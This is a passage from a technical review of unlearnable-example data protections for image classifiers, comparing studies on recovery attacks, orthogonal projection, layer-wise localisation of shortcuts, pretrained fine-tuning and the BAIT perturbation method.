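| OPS plus error-minimising | 20.11% | 38.98% | +3.01 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% | −1.88 |

*Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18, as measured by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The last column is in percentage points.*

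The control makes this much stronger evidence of learning than the recovery attack. The poisoned network and the random one have the same architecture, get the same amount of clean data and are fitted the same way. The only difference is that the poisoned network trained on protected images, so the clean images can't account for a gap of 20 or 30 points. In the recovery attack, the clean images could account for all of the improvement.

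It's less clear whether the network learned its features from the pictures or from the noise. Fowl and colleagues found that error-maximising noise contains usable object features, so a poisoned network could have learned them from the noise. Random and autoregressive noise contain no features of objects such as ships or horses, so a network trained on pictures protected with either type must have learned any useful features from the pictures.

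The smaller gains deserve less weight. Each poisoned network's score is the highest test accuracy among 60 saved versions, which gives it an advantage over a random network with only one. The plot captions also list the random control at 40% instead of 35.97%, which would eliminate the gain for sample-wise error-minimising noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also point out that every poisoned network beat the control on test loss. But this was easy to do, because the control's loss was 2.379, worse than the 2.303 it would have scored by giving all ten classes equal probability.

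### When the features appear and disappear

For random and autoregressive noise, the best features appeared in the first few epochs and then deteriorated. For error-maximising noise and NTGA, the features improved throughout training, and the final network trained on error-maximising noise reached nearly 70% accuracy with a new last layer. Huang and colleagues saw a similar early peak when they added a protected "ship" class to CIFAR-100. The network recognised about 60% of clean ships early in training but later lost that ability.

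Sandoval-Segura and colleagues think the noise gradually corrupts the weights. Weight decay, a standard setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, may also play a part. Once the shortcut has brought the loss close to zero, almost nothing pushes back to preserve the features that respond to pictures. With the settings they used, a weight that gets no support from the loss would shrink over a full run to about

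$$e^{-23{,}460\,\times\,0.05\,\times\,10\,\times\,0.0005} \approx 0.3\%$$

of its original size. The factors in the exponent are the number of steps, the average step size, the amplification from momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), and the decay rate. Error-maximising noise would escape this if the network needs picture-like features to read the noise, because the loss would then keep supporting them. Repeating the experiment without weight decay would test the idea.

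Other architectures gave different results. A vision transformer learned useful features from all eleven datasets. Even after training on class-wise error-minimising noise, its features gave 44.90% accuracy, against 37.40% for its random control. With GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, random features scored 48.08%, and training on autoregressive noise or either form of error-minimising noise made them worse. Results also varied by dataset. Of the four perturbations Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, only error-maximising noise left ResNet-18 with better features than random weights (87.06% against 32.05%). On CIFAR-100, networks trained on error-maximising and random noise reached 44.37% and 47.41%, against 8.13% for the control.

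### What this means for the repaired networks

Wang and colleagues used class-wise noise in all their experiments. Class-wise error-minimising noise is the only perturbation in the table that left ResNet-18 with worse features than random weights. Retraining the last layer raised such a network's accuracy to only 34%, while the recovery attack raised it to nearly 80%. The extra clean images in some of the repairs are unlikely to explain much of that difference. The repair must have changed the features, and the new features probably came from the clean images. For this perturbation, new learning is therefore the better explanation for most of the restored accuracy. This isn't certain, because retraining the last layer only tests whether a weighted sum of the final features can separate the classes. Earlier layers could hold useful information that later layers scramble.

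For targeted error-maximising noise, the evidence instead points to recovered knowledge. Replacing only the last layer was enough to reach 70% accuracy, which supports the idea that these networks recover so well because they already have good features and only map them to the wrong labels.

Even so, 70% is slightly below the roughly 75% that the earlier extrapolation gives for training from scratch on the same number of clean images. The network learned something from the protected data, but perhaps nothing it couldn't have learned from 5,000 clean images. To know whether the trainer has gained anything, someone would need to fine-tune the whole network from those features and see whether it is more accurate than one trained from scratch.

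### How to test it directly

The recovery attack could settle much of this if it started from several different networks. Wang and colleagues compare classifiers trained on different perturbations with one another, but they don't report a random start or clean-only training. A fuller experiment would use the same clean images, radius, step size and number of epochs for each of these starting points:

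- a network trained on the protected data;
- a network with random weights;
- a network trained on clean but unrelated images, such as house numbers;
- a network trained on the same perturbations added to unrelated images.

If the poisoned network recovered no more accuracy than the random one, the clean images would be enough to explain the result. If it beat the random network but only matched the one trained on house numbers, it would probably have learned general visual features, such as edge detectors, that any collection of photographs could supply. If it beat both, a data owner would have more reason to worry. The network trained only on the perturbations has learned the shortcut without seeing the protected pictures, so comparing it with the poisoned network would show whether some of the benefit comes from the perturbations alone.

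Training from random weights normally moves them much further than the radius of 1, so a random network might fail within that limit only because it has too far to go. That would show that the poisoned weights are closer to a good solution, but someone training a network doesn't have to stay within the limit. The experiment should therefore also run without a limit, and with the radius scaled to the size of each network's weights. It should use 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the clean images, with several random draws of each, because any contribution from the poisoned network should be easiest to see when clean data are scarce.

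In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, replaced more and more of its layers with random ones, and trained each version on protected CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the original layers remained, so the starting weights affect what a network learns. Because they trained on protected images rather than clean ones, their experiment shows how well existing features help a network resist the shortcut, but leaves open how much a poisoned network's weights contribute to its repair.

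## Where in the trained network does the shortcut sit?

If the shortcut occupied a few known weights, a trainer could delete those and leave the rest alone. Nobody appears to have traced a shortcut to particular weights or units of a poisoned classifier, though there is good evidence about where some shortcuts lie in the image and rougher evidence about which layers pick them up.

### Ten directions in the image

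Yu and colleagues attributed the protection to perturbations that a linear classifier can sort by class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated their test on newer methods, subtracting each clean image from its protected version and fitting a linear classifier to the differences. The classifier sorted autoregressive noise with only 39.58% accuracy, but every other type almost perfectly. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) applies the same idea by building its perturbations with linear classifiers alone.

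If a linear classifier can find the shortcut, a trainer can use one to remove it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call their method orthogonal projection. On CIFAR-10 it has four steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the pixels of the protected images. This gives a matrix $W$ with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one column of pixel weights for each class.
2. Find ten perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions as those columns, and collect them in a matrix $Q$.
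3. Remove the part of every image that lies along those vectors:

$$x_r = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

4. Train a new network on the results.

In the toy example with ships and horses, the only direction to remove is the speckle. Removing it changes the detector's sum from around +96 for ships and −96 for horses to zero for both, and leaves the image's other 3,071 dimensions unchanged.

| Perturbation | Linear classifier, protected images | ResNet-18, ordinary training | ResNet-18, after projection |
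|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 53.94% | 94.37% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 100% | 14.49% | 89.98% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 100% | 15.35% | 87.94% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 100% | 25.75% | 87.99% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100% | 24.56% | 65.17% |
| Robust Unlearnable Examples | 77.21% | 26.86% | 25.83% |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 62.40% | 7.96% | 14.74% |
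| Autoregressive | 53.97% | 13.77% | 13.03% |
| NTGA | 31.48% | 40.78% | 82.21% |

*Results on CIFAR-10 from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The linear classifier's score is on the images it was fitted to; the ResNet-18 scores are on clean test images.*

For class-wise error-minimising noise, OPS and the linearly separable patterns, removing ten directions out of 3,072 undoes nearly all of the protection. Sample-wise error-minimising noise keeps some of its effect, so the ten directions removed hold only part of its shortcut. With targeted error-maximising noise, the linear classifier mostly learns the pictures, so the projection mostly removes image features instead of the shortcut. NTGA is an exception, since the linear classifier does badly on its images but the projection still works. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it.

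The result for autoregressive noise is also less settled than the table suggests. Zhu and colleagues reached 84.69% with the same projection, compared with 13.03% here. The two groups may have generated the noise or trained the linear classifier differently.

The projection lowers accuracy more when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100 it removes a hundred directions, and accuracy on clean data falls from 74.14% to 26.78%. Accuracy is higher, at 51.23%, on data protected with class-wise random noise, probably because the linear classifier picks up the noise, so the projection removes less of the image.

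Orthogonal projection changes the data, but in a fully connected network the same change could be made to the weights. If the first layer multiplies the image by a matrix $A$, then

$$A(x - QQ^{\top}x) = (A - AQQ^{\top})x$$

so subtracting $AQQ^{\top}$ from the first layer's weights would blind the network to those directions. ResNet-18 has no such simple edit, because its first layer slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position. Even where the edit is possible, it wouldn't repair a poisoned classifier by itself. The network would lose the shortcut but still lack the features it never learned, which is why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues train a new network after the projection.

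### Patterns that need a deeper network

Autoregressive noise shows that a shortcut can be simple without being linear. A small sliding filter can detect the dependence between neighbouring pixels anywhere in the image, although no single pixel has a consistent value across the class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a two-layer convolutional network can separate this noise by class. They suggest that simplicity may describe effective perturbations better than linearity does.

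Zhu and colleagues trained networks of different kinds on the same protected data, which gives a rough idea of the machinery each shortcut needs.

| Training data | Two-layer network | Three-layer network | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.15% | 62.12% | 80.68% | 94.45% |
| Error-minimising | 32.50% | 28.54% | 26.30% | 24.17% |
| Error-maximising | 55.78% | 61.03% | 31.38% | 11.21% |
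| Autoregressive | 56.75% | 62.02% | 73.33% | 17.41% |

*Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy, from Zhu and colleagues. The two- and three-layer networks are fully connected; LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.*

The fully connected networks learn from data with error-maximising or autoregressive noise almost as well as from clean data. Error-minimising noise impairs learning in every network in the table, so the detector for it could in principle be in the first layer. Autoregressive noise barely affects LeNet-5, even though a network that small should be able to detect it, so being able to detect a pattern is evidently not enough to make a network rely on it instead of the image content.

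Zhu and colleagues conclude from tests like these that unlearnable examples affect deeper networks more. For error-minimising noise, that is mostly because deeper networks are more accurate after clean training. From the two-layer network to ResNet-18, accuracy after clean training rises by 38 points, while accuracy after training on the noise falls by only eight.

### Which layers stop learning?

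The arithmetic of the toy speckle suggests that a network stops learning about pictures once the shortcut has brought the loss close to zero. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, tried to measure this layer by layer. Their Sharpness-Aware Learnability (SAL) is the largest change in training loss that a small change to one layer can cause while the other layers stay fixed:

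$$\mathrm{SAL}(\theta_l,\epsilon,t) = \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \epsilon} \big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v;\mathcal{D}_{tr}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_l;\mathcal{D}_{tr})\big|$$

Here $\theta_l$ denotes the weights of layer $l$ at epoch $t$, and $\mathcal{D}_{tr}$ is the training data. The search for the worst change took ten steps, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.05.

The Unlearnable Distance (UD) summarizes a dataset in a single number. SAL values from clean training are sorted into a high and a low group, and any value above the midpoint between the two group averages counts as learnable. UD is the average number of learnable values during training on protected data divided by the average number during clean training. Despite the name, a smaller distance means stronger protection.

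In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the count averaged 3.32 in clean training and 0.62 with error-minimising noise, which gives a UD of 0.187. OPS had a UD of 0.157. In both cases, most layers had low SAL, which fell further during training. Error-maximising noise, by contrast, had a UD of 1.639. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the network keeps learning, but learns the wrong things, and they don't count such data as truly unlearnable. Their interpretation fits the last-layer retraining results, which showed that networks trained on this noise contain good features.

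However, a layer with low SAL may still be able to learn. In the toy network, the log-odds for the correct label reached 9.6, and lowering them by 1 raises the loss by about 0.0001. The same shift in a network whose log-odds are only 1 raises the loss by 0.38, over 3,000 times as much. SAL is therefore bound to be low in any network that labels its training data confidently. The same weights can be very sensitive on clean images, as the recovery attack on networks trained with error-minimising noise showed. SAL measured on clean images would be a better guide to which layers to repair.

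UD also predicts accuracy poorly outside CIFAR-10. On a hundred ImageNet classes, error-minimising and error-maximising noise both reduced accuracy to 1.20%, but their UDs were 0.011 and 2.269. OPS reduced accuracy to 3.30% with a UD of 1.430. Protection can evidently work without reducing the number of learnable layers.

Some values in the comparison between architectures also appear to use the wrong clean count. UD is defined as comparing clean and protected training in the same architecture, but the published values for OPS and error-maximising noise in the other three architectures match the results of dividing by ResNet-18's clean count. Using each architecture's own clean count raises the UD for OPS from 0.340 to about 1.64 in ResNet-50, and from 0.818 to about 2.36 in a vision transformer.

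Ye and colleagues also suggest that only a few key parameters fail to update properly. They base this on plots of the training paths of a small linear classifier and of LeNet-5, in which two directions accounted for over 90% of the variation. Each direction is a combination of many weights, so the plots don't show which weights a trainer could edit.

### Training on several tasks at once

A shortcut that predicts the label "kitchen" doesn't help a network estimate how far away the wall is. Ye and colleagues trained one ResNet-based model to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and segment images, using Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes annotated for many tasks. Error-minimising noise, OPS and other perturbations hardly affected performance on any of the four tasks, changing the results of clean training about as much as random noise does.

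One explanation is that the other tasks keep the loss high, so the shared layers keep learning about the image. Ye and colleagues argue similarly that a single weight can't easily be learnable for one task and unlearnable for another. But this doesn't fully explain why scene classification also survived, since the part of the model that classifies scenes could still have used the shortcut. Ye and colleagues also optimised error-minimising noise against pairs of tasks, and it failed both for similar pairs (classifying objects and scenes) and for dissimilar ones. They suspect that the perturbations are more fragile here. Training the same model on scene classification alone, with the same images and perturbations, would show how much of the failure comes from the extra tasks.

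### When features stop following the picture

Zhu and colleagues describe the damage in terms of the network's features, the numbers that reach its last layer. Let $Z$ be the features of a clean image and $Z'$ those of its protected version. Their mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(Z,Z') = H(Z') - H(Z' \mid Z)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the network responds mainly to the picture, the two sets of features are closely related. If it responds mainly to the perturbation, the clean features reveal less about the protected ones. The main claim is that effective unlearnable examples always reduce this quantity, and that a larger reduction goes with lower accuracy.

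Mutual information is hard to estimate for hundreds of features at once, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions and averaged the estimates. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean data scored 0.712 and harmless random noise 0.675. Every effective perturbation scored lower, from 0.640 for error-minimising noise to 0.497 for MI-UE, which Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information. Three other estimation methods gave different values but a similar trend.

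Across ten datasets, the rank correlation between the drop in accuracy and the drop in mutual information was 0.78. Without the harmless random noise and MI-UE itself, the correlation among the other eight is 0.57. Random orderings of eight items would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in seven.

Changing the perturbations gives better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues added a mutual information penalty to error-minimising noise, estimated mutual information fell from 0.640 to 0.534 and accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. MI-UE, which pulls the features of images in the same class together, reduced accuracy to 9.95%, the lowest of the methods they compared.

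Their results under adversarial training are harder to reconcile with the account. With error-minimising noise, mutual information was 0.073 below the clean value, almost the same gap as in ordinary training (0.072). But accuracy was only half a point lower than with clean data, compared with 70 points lower in ordinary training. Nearly the same loss of mutual information can therefore occur with a large or a very small drop in accuracy.

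The supporting theorem doesn't close this gap. Under some assumptions about the features, including that they follow a normal distribution within each class, it gives

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{protected}} - 4I(Z,Z') + 4H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

where $R$ is the expected error on each kind of data, $Y$ is the label and $d$ is a measure of the difference between the two sets of features. Lower mutual information raises this ceiling on the error for clean images, but nothing forces the error to rise with it. With ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the ceiling has no force unless the mutual information is above 2.

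### Do shortcuts share features with the real classes?

The shortcut would be safer to delete if it used different weights from the features that recognise ships and horses. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on data in which the target class was 90% protected and 10% clean. They then tried to remove the effect of the clean data, using influence functions to estimate how the weights would differ without it.

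For error-minimising noise, TUE and PUE, this usually also lowered accuracy on the protected images from 100%. With TUE, it fell below 1% in six of the eight classes tested. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these perturbations overlap with the features that distinguish the real classes. They report that accuracy stayed high for OPS, whose pixel-level signal seems more independent of those features.

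The contrast is less clear in the individual results. For aeroplanes, accuracy on the protected images fell to 76% with error-minimising noise and 72% with OPS. For dogs, it fell to 0% with error-minimising noise and 48% with OPS. These figures come from the stronger of two deletion settings, which was stronger for TUE and PUE than for OPS, so part of the apparent difference may come from deletion strength.

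By contrast, networks retrained from scratch without the clean tenth still labelled nearly 100% of the protected images correctly. With error-minimising noise, they recognised fewer than 8% of the deleted clean images. The shortcut can therefore exist without the features needed to recognise clean members of the class. Any overlap between the two must come from how a network trained on both kinds of image stores them.

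If making a network forget clean dogs also affects protected dogs, shared features might not be the cause. The easiest way to make the network forget clean dogs may be to lower its score for "dog" on every image, including images of protected dogs. Repeating the deletion with the last layer frozen would help to rule this out.

### Evidence from separate layers

Last-layer retraining works poorly for class-wise error-minimising noise, which points to damage in earlier layers. Two studies of training suggest that the earliest layers matter most. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) reports that shallow layers that learn the perturbation pass on harmful activations, making deeper layers more likely to learn the wrong thing too. It proposes adjusting each layer's learning rate when the network starts to fit the perturbation, which recovers clean accuracy. *Channel-Level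 Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that frozen shallow layers pretrained on ordinary images filter out much of the perturbation before it reaches the rest of the network.

Both results show where a trainer can stop the shortcut from forming. A finished network may still store it elsewhere, since every signal has to pass through the shallow layers first. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examines storage more directly, though it studies shortcuts in general, not protective perturbations. It compares networks trained on data with and without a shortcut and estimates how much each layer contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. These contributions were spread across the whole network. Shallow layers mostly encoded the misleading feature, while deep layers mostly lost the useful ones. If poisoned classifiers are similar, the deep layers would still need repair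 after the shortcut was deleted from the shallow ones.

The recovery attack could test where the shortcut sits if it changed only one layer at a time, within a radius scaled to that layer's weights. Another test is to run a clean image and its protected version through the poisoned classifier, copy activations from the protected run into the clean one, one layer at a time, and find the first layer where this changes the predicted label. Repeating the swap with smaller groups of units could narrow the location further.

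### Does fine-tuning remove the shortcut?

A network can recover its accuracy on clean images without losing the shortcut. Suppose fine-tuning gives the toy network a new detector for hulls and legs, which adds 5 to the log-odds of "ship" for images of ships and subtracts 5 for images of horses. On clean images, the old speckle detector shifts the log-odds by only about 1.4 in either direction, so the network is almost always right. But if someone adds the ship speckle to a horse, the old detector contributes +9.6. The total is then +4.6, and the network assigns a 99% probability to "ship". The old detector rarely causes a mistake on clean images, so gradient descent can barely reduce the loss on them by removing it.

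Larger networks can behave this way too. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether two trained networks can be joined by a straight line in weight space along which the loss stays low. The points on the line between weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" shows that if the loss rises along the straight line between two trained networks' weights, the networks rely on different mechanisms, meaning that different changes to the input leave their predictions unaffected. The paper uses this result to show that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a network's reliance on a spurious feature. It also proposes a form of fine-tuning designed to change the mechanism, and tests it on synthetic datasets.

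Lubana and colleagues' warning applies to weight repair, although they did not study unlearnable examples. The recovery attack keeps the repaired network very close to the poisoned one, so it is plausible that much of the old mechanism survives.

*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) describes a simple way to check for the shortcut when the perturbations are class-wise. The test adds them to the test images in three ways, matching the image's true class, a wrong class or a randomly chosen class. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut should score 100%, 0% and chance level respectively, while a repaired network that no longer uses it should score about the same each time. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues scored their repaired networks on clean images, where a network that has lost the shortcut can get the same score as one that still has it but relies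 more on other features. The difference would matter to a trainer whose model later receives new images from the same data owner with the same class-wise noise.

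## Does the protection survive fine-tuning from pretrained weights?

The recovery attack uses clean data after training on protected data. A trainer can also use clean data first, by fine-tuning on the protected images from weights that someone else has pretrained on a large public dataset such as ImageNet. This needs no clean copy of the protected data, and it is a common way to build a classifier because it takes fewer labelled images than training from scratch.

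In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) froze a pretrained network and trained only a new last layer on images with error-minimising noise. They found the noise much less effective than usual. But a frozen network can't learn to detect the noise, so their result doesn't show what happens when all the weights can change.

### What pretraining does to existing perturbations

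In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues gave an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 a new last layer for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then fine-tuned all the weights on protected images. They also tried weights pretrained on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The methods they tested include game-theoretic perturbations, which treat the data owner and the trainer as players in a game where the owner moves first. BAIT is Li and colleagues' own method.

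| Perturbation | Random start | Pretrained on SVHN | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 28.33% | 48.58% | 61.82% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 49.00% | 82.26% | 82.72% |
| Robust Unlearnable Examples | 15.18% | 37.91% | 60.88% | 74.46% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 13.54% | 38.53% | 60.64% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic | 13.25% | 15.55% | 27.05% | 23.17% |
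| BAIT | 10.18% | 9.75% | 20.58% | 14.40% |

*Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy after training on protected data from different starting weights, as measured by Li and colleagues.*

Fine-tuning the ImageNet weights on clean CIFAR-10 gave 84.10% accuracy, so Transferable Unlearnable Examples reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. The clean score is below the usual 95%, probably because the ImageNet version of ResNet-18 shrinks its input heavily in the first layers, which suits large photographs better than tiny ones. On CIFAR-100, error-minimising noise reduced accuracy only slightly, from 55.73% with clean data to 55.53%.

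The benefit of pretraining depends on how closely the pretraining data resemble the protected data. Pretraining on house numbers helped much less with CIFAR-10 than pretraining on photographs of objects. Likewise, ImageNet weights reached only 37.55% accuracy when fine-tuned on house numbers protected with error-minimising noise, compared with 90.96% when fine-tuned on clean data.

The game-theoretic perturbations are a partial exception, as they protected the data well only in some networks. On CIFAR-10, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy despite them.

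### How much the trainer learns from the protected images

In these experiments, the network saw no clean CIFAR-10 images and started with a new last layer. Its visual features may have come from ImageNet, but it could have learned which features go with which label only from the protected data. These experiments are therefore better evidence than the recovery attack that a network can extract knowledge from protected data.

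Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the ImageNet weights on smaller amounts of clean CIFAR-10 data. The network reached 67.57% accuracy with 5,000 clean images, 73.88% with 10,000, and 82.97% with 40,000. Fine-tuning on the 50,000 images protected with Transferable Unlearnable Examples was therefore roughly as useful as fine-tuning on 35,000 to 40,000 clean ones. The equivalent was 10,000 to 15,000 clean images for Robust Unlearnable Examples and fewer than 5,000 for error-minimising noise.

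Fine-tuning on a mix of clean and protected data gives a similar result. Adding 40,000 images with error-minimising noise to 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy from 73.88% to 80.52%, about 65% of the gain that unprotected images would have brought. When Huang and colleagues used the same split but started from random weights, the protected images brought only about a quarter of the gain they would have brought without the noise.

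### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose the toy network that has to tell ships from horses, when every image carries a speckle, starts with pretrained layers. These layers produce a picture feature that is +1 for ships and −1 for horses, but they respond to the speckle with only +0.1 or −0.1. Gradient descent changes each weight in the last layer in proportion to the size of its feature, so the weight on the picture feature grows ten times as fast as the weight on the speckle. A feature's contribution to the log-odds is its size times its weight, so the picture contributes a hundred times as much as the speckle. By the time the loss is close to zero, the network relies almost entirely on the picture. A network with random starting weights has no ready-made ship feature, so it learns to rely on the speckle instead.

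Li and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell as they replaced pretrained blocks with random ones, which supports the idea that the pretrained features keep accuracy high. This is a better-controlled comparison than the one between the first and last columns of the table. The random-start score for error-minimising noise, 16.42%, is identical to the one Huang and colleagues published for class-wise noise, so it may be their result rather than a new measurement. If so, the columns could differ in more than their starting weights. However, because the layer-replacement experiment replaced blocks cumulatively, it doesn't show how much each one matters by itself.

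Li and colleagues also measured how much the weights moved, by adding up the changes from one epoch to the next:

$$v_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2$$

where $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in the weights during epoch $i$. They divided each total by the largest final total among the six runs they compared. On error-minimising noise, the pretrained network moved about as much as on clean data, and far more than a randomly started network did on the same noise. Its training accuracy and clean test accuracy also rose together, which suggests that it was learning about the pictures.

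The total includes movements that later cancel out, so it isn't comparable with the radius in the recovery attack. Movement alone is also weak evidence of what a network has learned, and the test accuracy is more useful here.

### Which pretrained layers help most?

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* loads an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, freezes some of its blocks and trains the rest on protected CIFAR-10.

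| Training data | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Error-minimising | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| NTGA | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| Robust Unlearnable Examples | 45.76% | 24.83% |
| Autoregressive | 79.27% | 12.41% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 43.19% | 13.96% |

*Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy, from* Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations.

Freezing the early blocks helps the trainer much more than freezing the late ones, by 67 points with autoregressive noise. Li and colleagues found the same tendency when they froze one layer at a time. Freezing either of the first two layers raised accuracy for several perturbations, while freezing the third or fourth lowered it. A trainer who suspects the data is protected can therefore improve the result by not updating the early layers.

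The paper calls the way these layers filter out the perturbation "semantic filtering", because pretraining on natural images makes them respond mainly to patterns that natural images contain. To measure it, the paper compares a layer's output $\Phi$ with and without the perturbation:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

This rate grew with depth in networks trained from scratch on protected data, but stayed low in the pretrained networks with frozen early layers. In the early stages of those networks, the features of clean and protected images had a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 means they point in the same direction).

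The paper attributes the filtering to spatial frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, which describe broad shapes, whereas the perturbations are relatively stronger in middle and high frequencies, which describe fine detail. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, provides some support. It found that removing high frequencies from protected images before training badly weakened several existing perturbations. This suggests that those perturbations depend on high frequencies, but because the filter was applied to the images, the experiment doesn't show whether pretrained layers remove the perturbations in the same way.

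A simpler explanation may be that freezing the early layers prevents them from learning to amplify the perturbation, whatever they learned before. A change of at most 8/255 is small compared with the image, so most layers will pass on only a small signal unless they are trained to amplify it. Freezing randomly initialized early layers and training the rest would test this. If the perturbation still failed to protect the data, freezing would explain much of the effect. Otherwise, the pretrained features would matter more.

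### BAIT: tying the perturbation to a wrong label

A data owner might try to make the protection survive fine-tuning by crafting perturbations on a pretrained surrogate. Li and colleagues tried this with three existing methods, and it made little difference for two of them. Accuracy, which is lower when protection is stronger, fell from 61.82% to 59.84% for error-minimising noise and from 82.72% to 82.65% for Transferable Unlearnable Examples. It fell more for Robust Unlearnable Examples, from 74.46% to 56.08%, but the method still protected the data poorly.

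The difficulty is in the objective. Error-minimising noise makes a ship easier to label "ship". A pretrained network already finds that easy, so the noise has little to add. BAIT, short for Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets, sets a harder task: the perturbation for horses must make even a picture of a ship look like a horse to the surrogate. In symbols:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i)\big]$$

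Here $x^i$ is an image from class $i$, $y^i$ is its label, $\delta^i$ is the perturbation for that class, and $j$ is a different class. The right-hand part simulates a trainer fitting the network to perturbed images with their true labels. The left-hand part adjusts the perturbation for class $j$ until it overrides the content of images from other classes.

The method alternates between the two:

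1. Copy the pretrained surrogate and train the copy for one step on ships with the ship perturbation, horses with the horse perturbation, and so on.
2. Put the horse perturbation on a ship, and adjust it to make the copy more likely to answer "horse".
3. Add the updated perturbations to their own classes and train the surrogate itself for one step.

The owner uses the wrong labels only while crafting the perturbations. In the published data, images of ships have the ship perturbation and the label "ship".

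Crafting uses progressively harder wrong classes in three stages. The first stage uses the class most easily confused with the true one, the second uses a random class, and the third uses the least similar class. On CIFAR-10, the first stage alone reduced a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.68%, the first two reduced it to 20.60%, and all three reduced it to 14.40%.

BAIT also worked on other architectures. Across four ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks, with perturbations made for each, accuracy was 14–22% on CIFAR-10, 21–28% on CIFAR-100 and 12–19% on SVHN. Perturbations made with ResNet-18 also transferred to other networks, including vision transformers, though protection was generally weaker on transformers. The perturbations also worked with other pretraining sources, as the table shows for CIFAR-10. BAIT's lead over older methods was sometimes small. On CIFAR-100, with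 weights pretrained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 22.89% with BAIT and 24.77% with Robust Unlearnable Examples.

### What could still undo BAIT?

Li and colleagues tested BAIT against JPEG compression and three kinds of augmentation that cut out or blend parts of images. The augmentations raised accuracy to 21.08% at most. Compression had little effect until the quality setting reached 20, where accuracy was 27.48%. At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% that clean images gave after the same compression. Li and colleagues discount this result because such strong compression visibly damages the images, but a trainer may not care about the damage if the classifier is accurate enough.

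The experiments on BAIT did not include adversarial training or purification, which uses another model to remove the perturbation from the images. They also did not include orthogonal projection, which almost completely removed class-wise error-minimising noise in the experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. Projection is an obvious method to test on BAIT, which also uses one perturbation per class.

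Repairing the model later by training it on clean data is also untested, though training on mixtures of clean and protected images gives a hint of what clean images can do. When 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were clean, accuracy rose from 14.40% to 71.88%, about four points above the 67.57% from those 5,000 images alone. Most of the rise therefore probably came from the clean images, and BAIT still kept the model from learning most of what it could have from the other 45,000.

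Fine-tuning the finished network on clean images might reach a similar score. The baseline to beat would be fine-tuning the original ImageNet weights on the same clean images with equal computation.

It's hard to predict whether a repair would work on a model fine-tuned with BAIT. After 60 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ImageNet accuracy had fallen by 55.28 points with clean images and 55.35 points with BAIT. Li and colleagues conclude that BAIT does no extra damage to the pretrained knowledge. If so, many useful features may survive, and a repair could use them. But similar losses in ImageNet accuracy don't show that the features are equally good for CIFAR-10. Retraining the last layer would test that directly.

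### Perturbations that pass through frozen layers

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* first crafts perturbations on a pretrained surrogate model. These held accuracy to 28% when the trainer started from the same pretrained weights as the surrogate, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when the trainer used a network with different pretraining.

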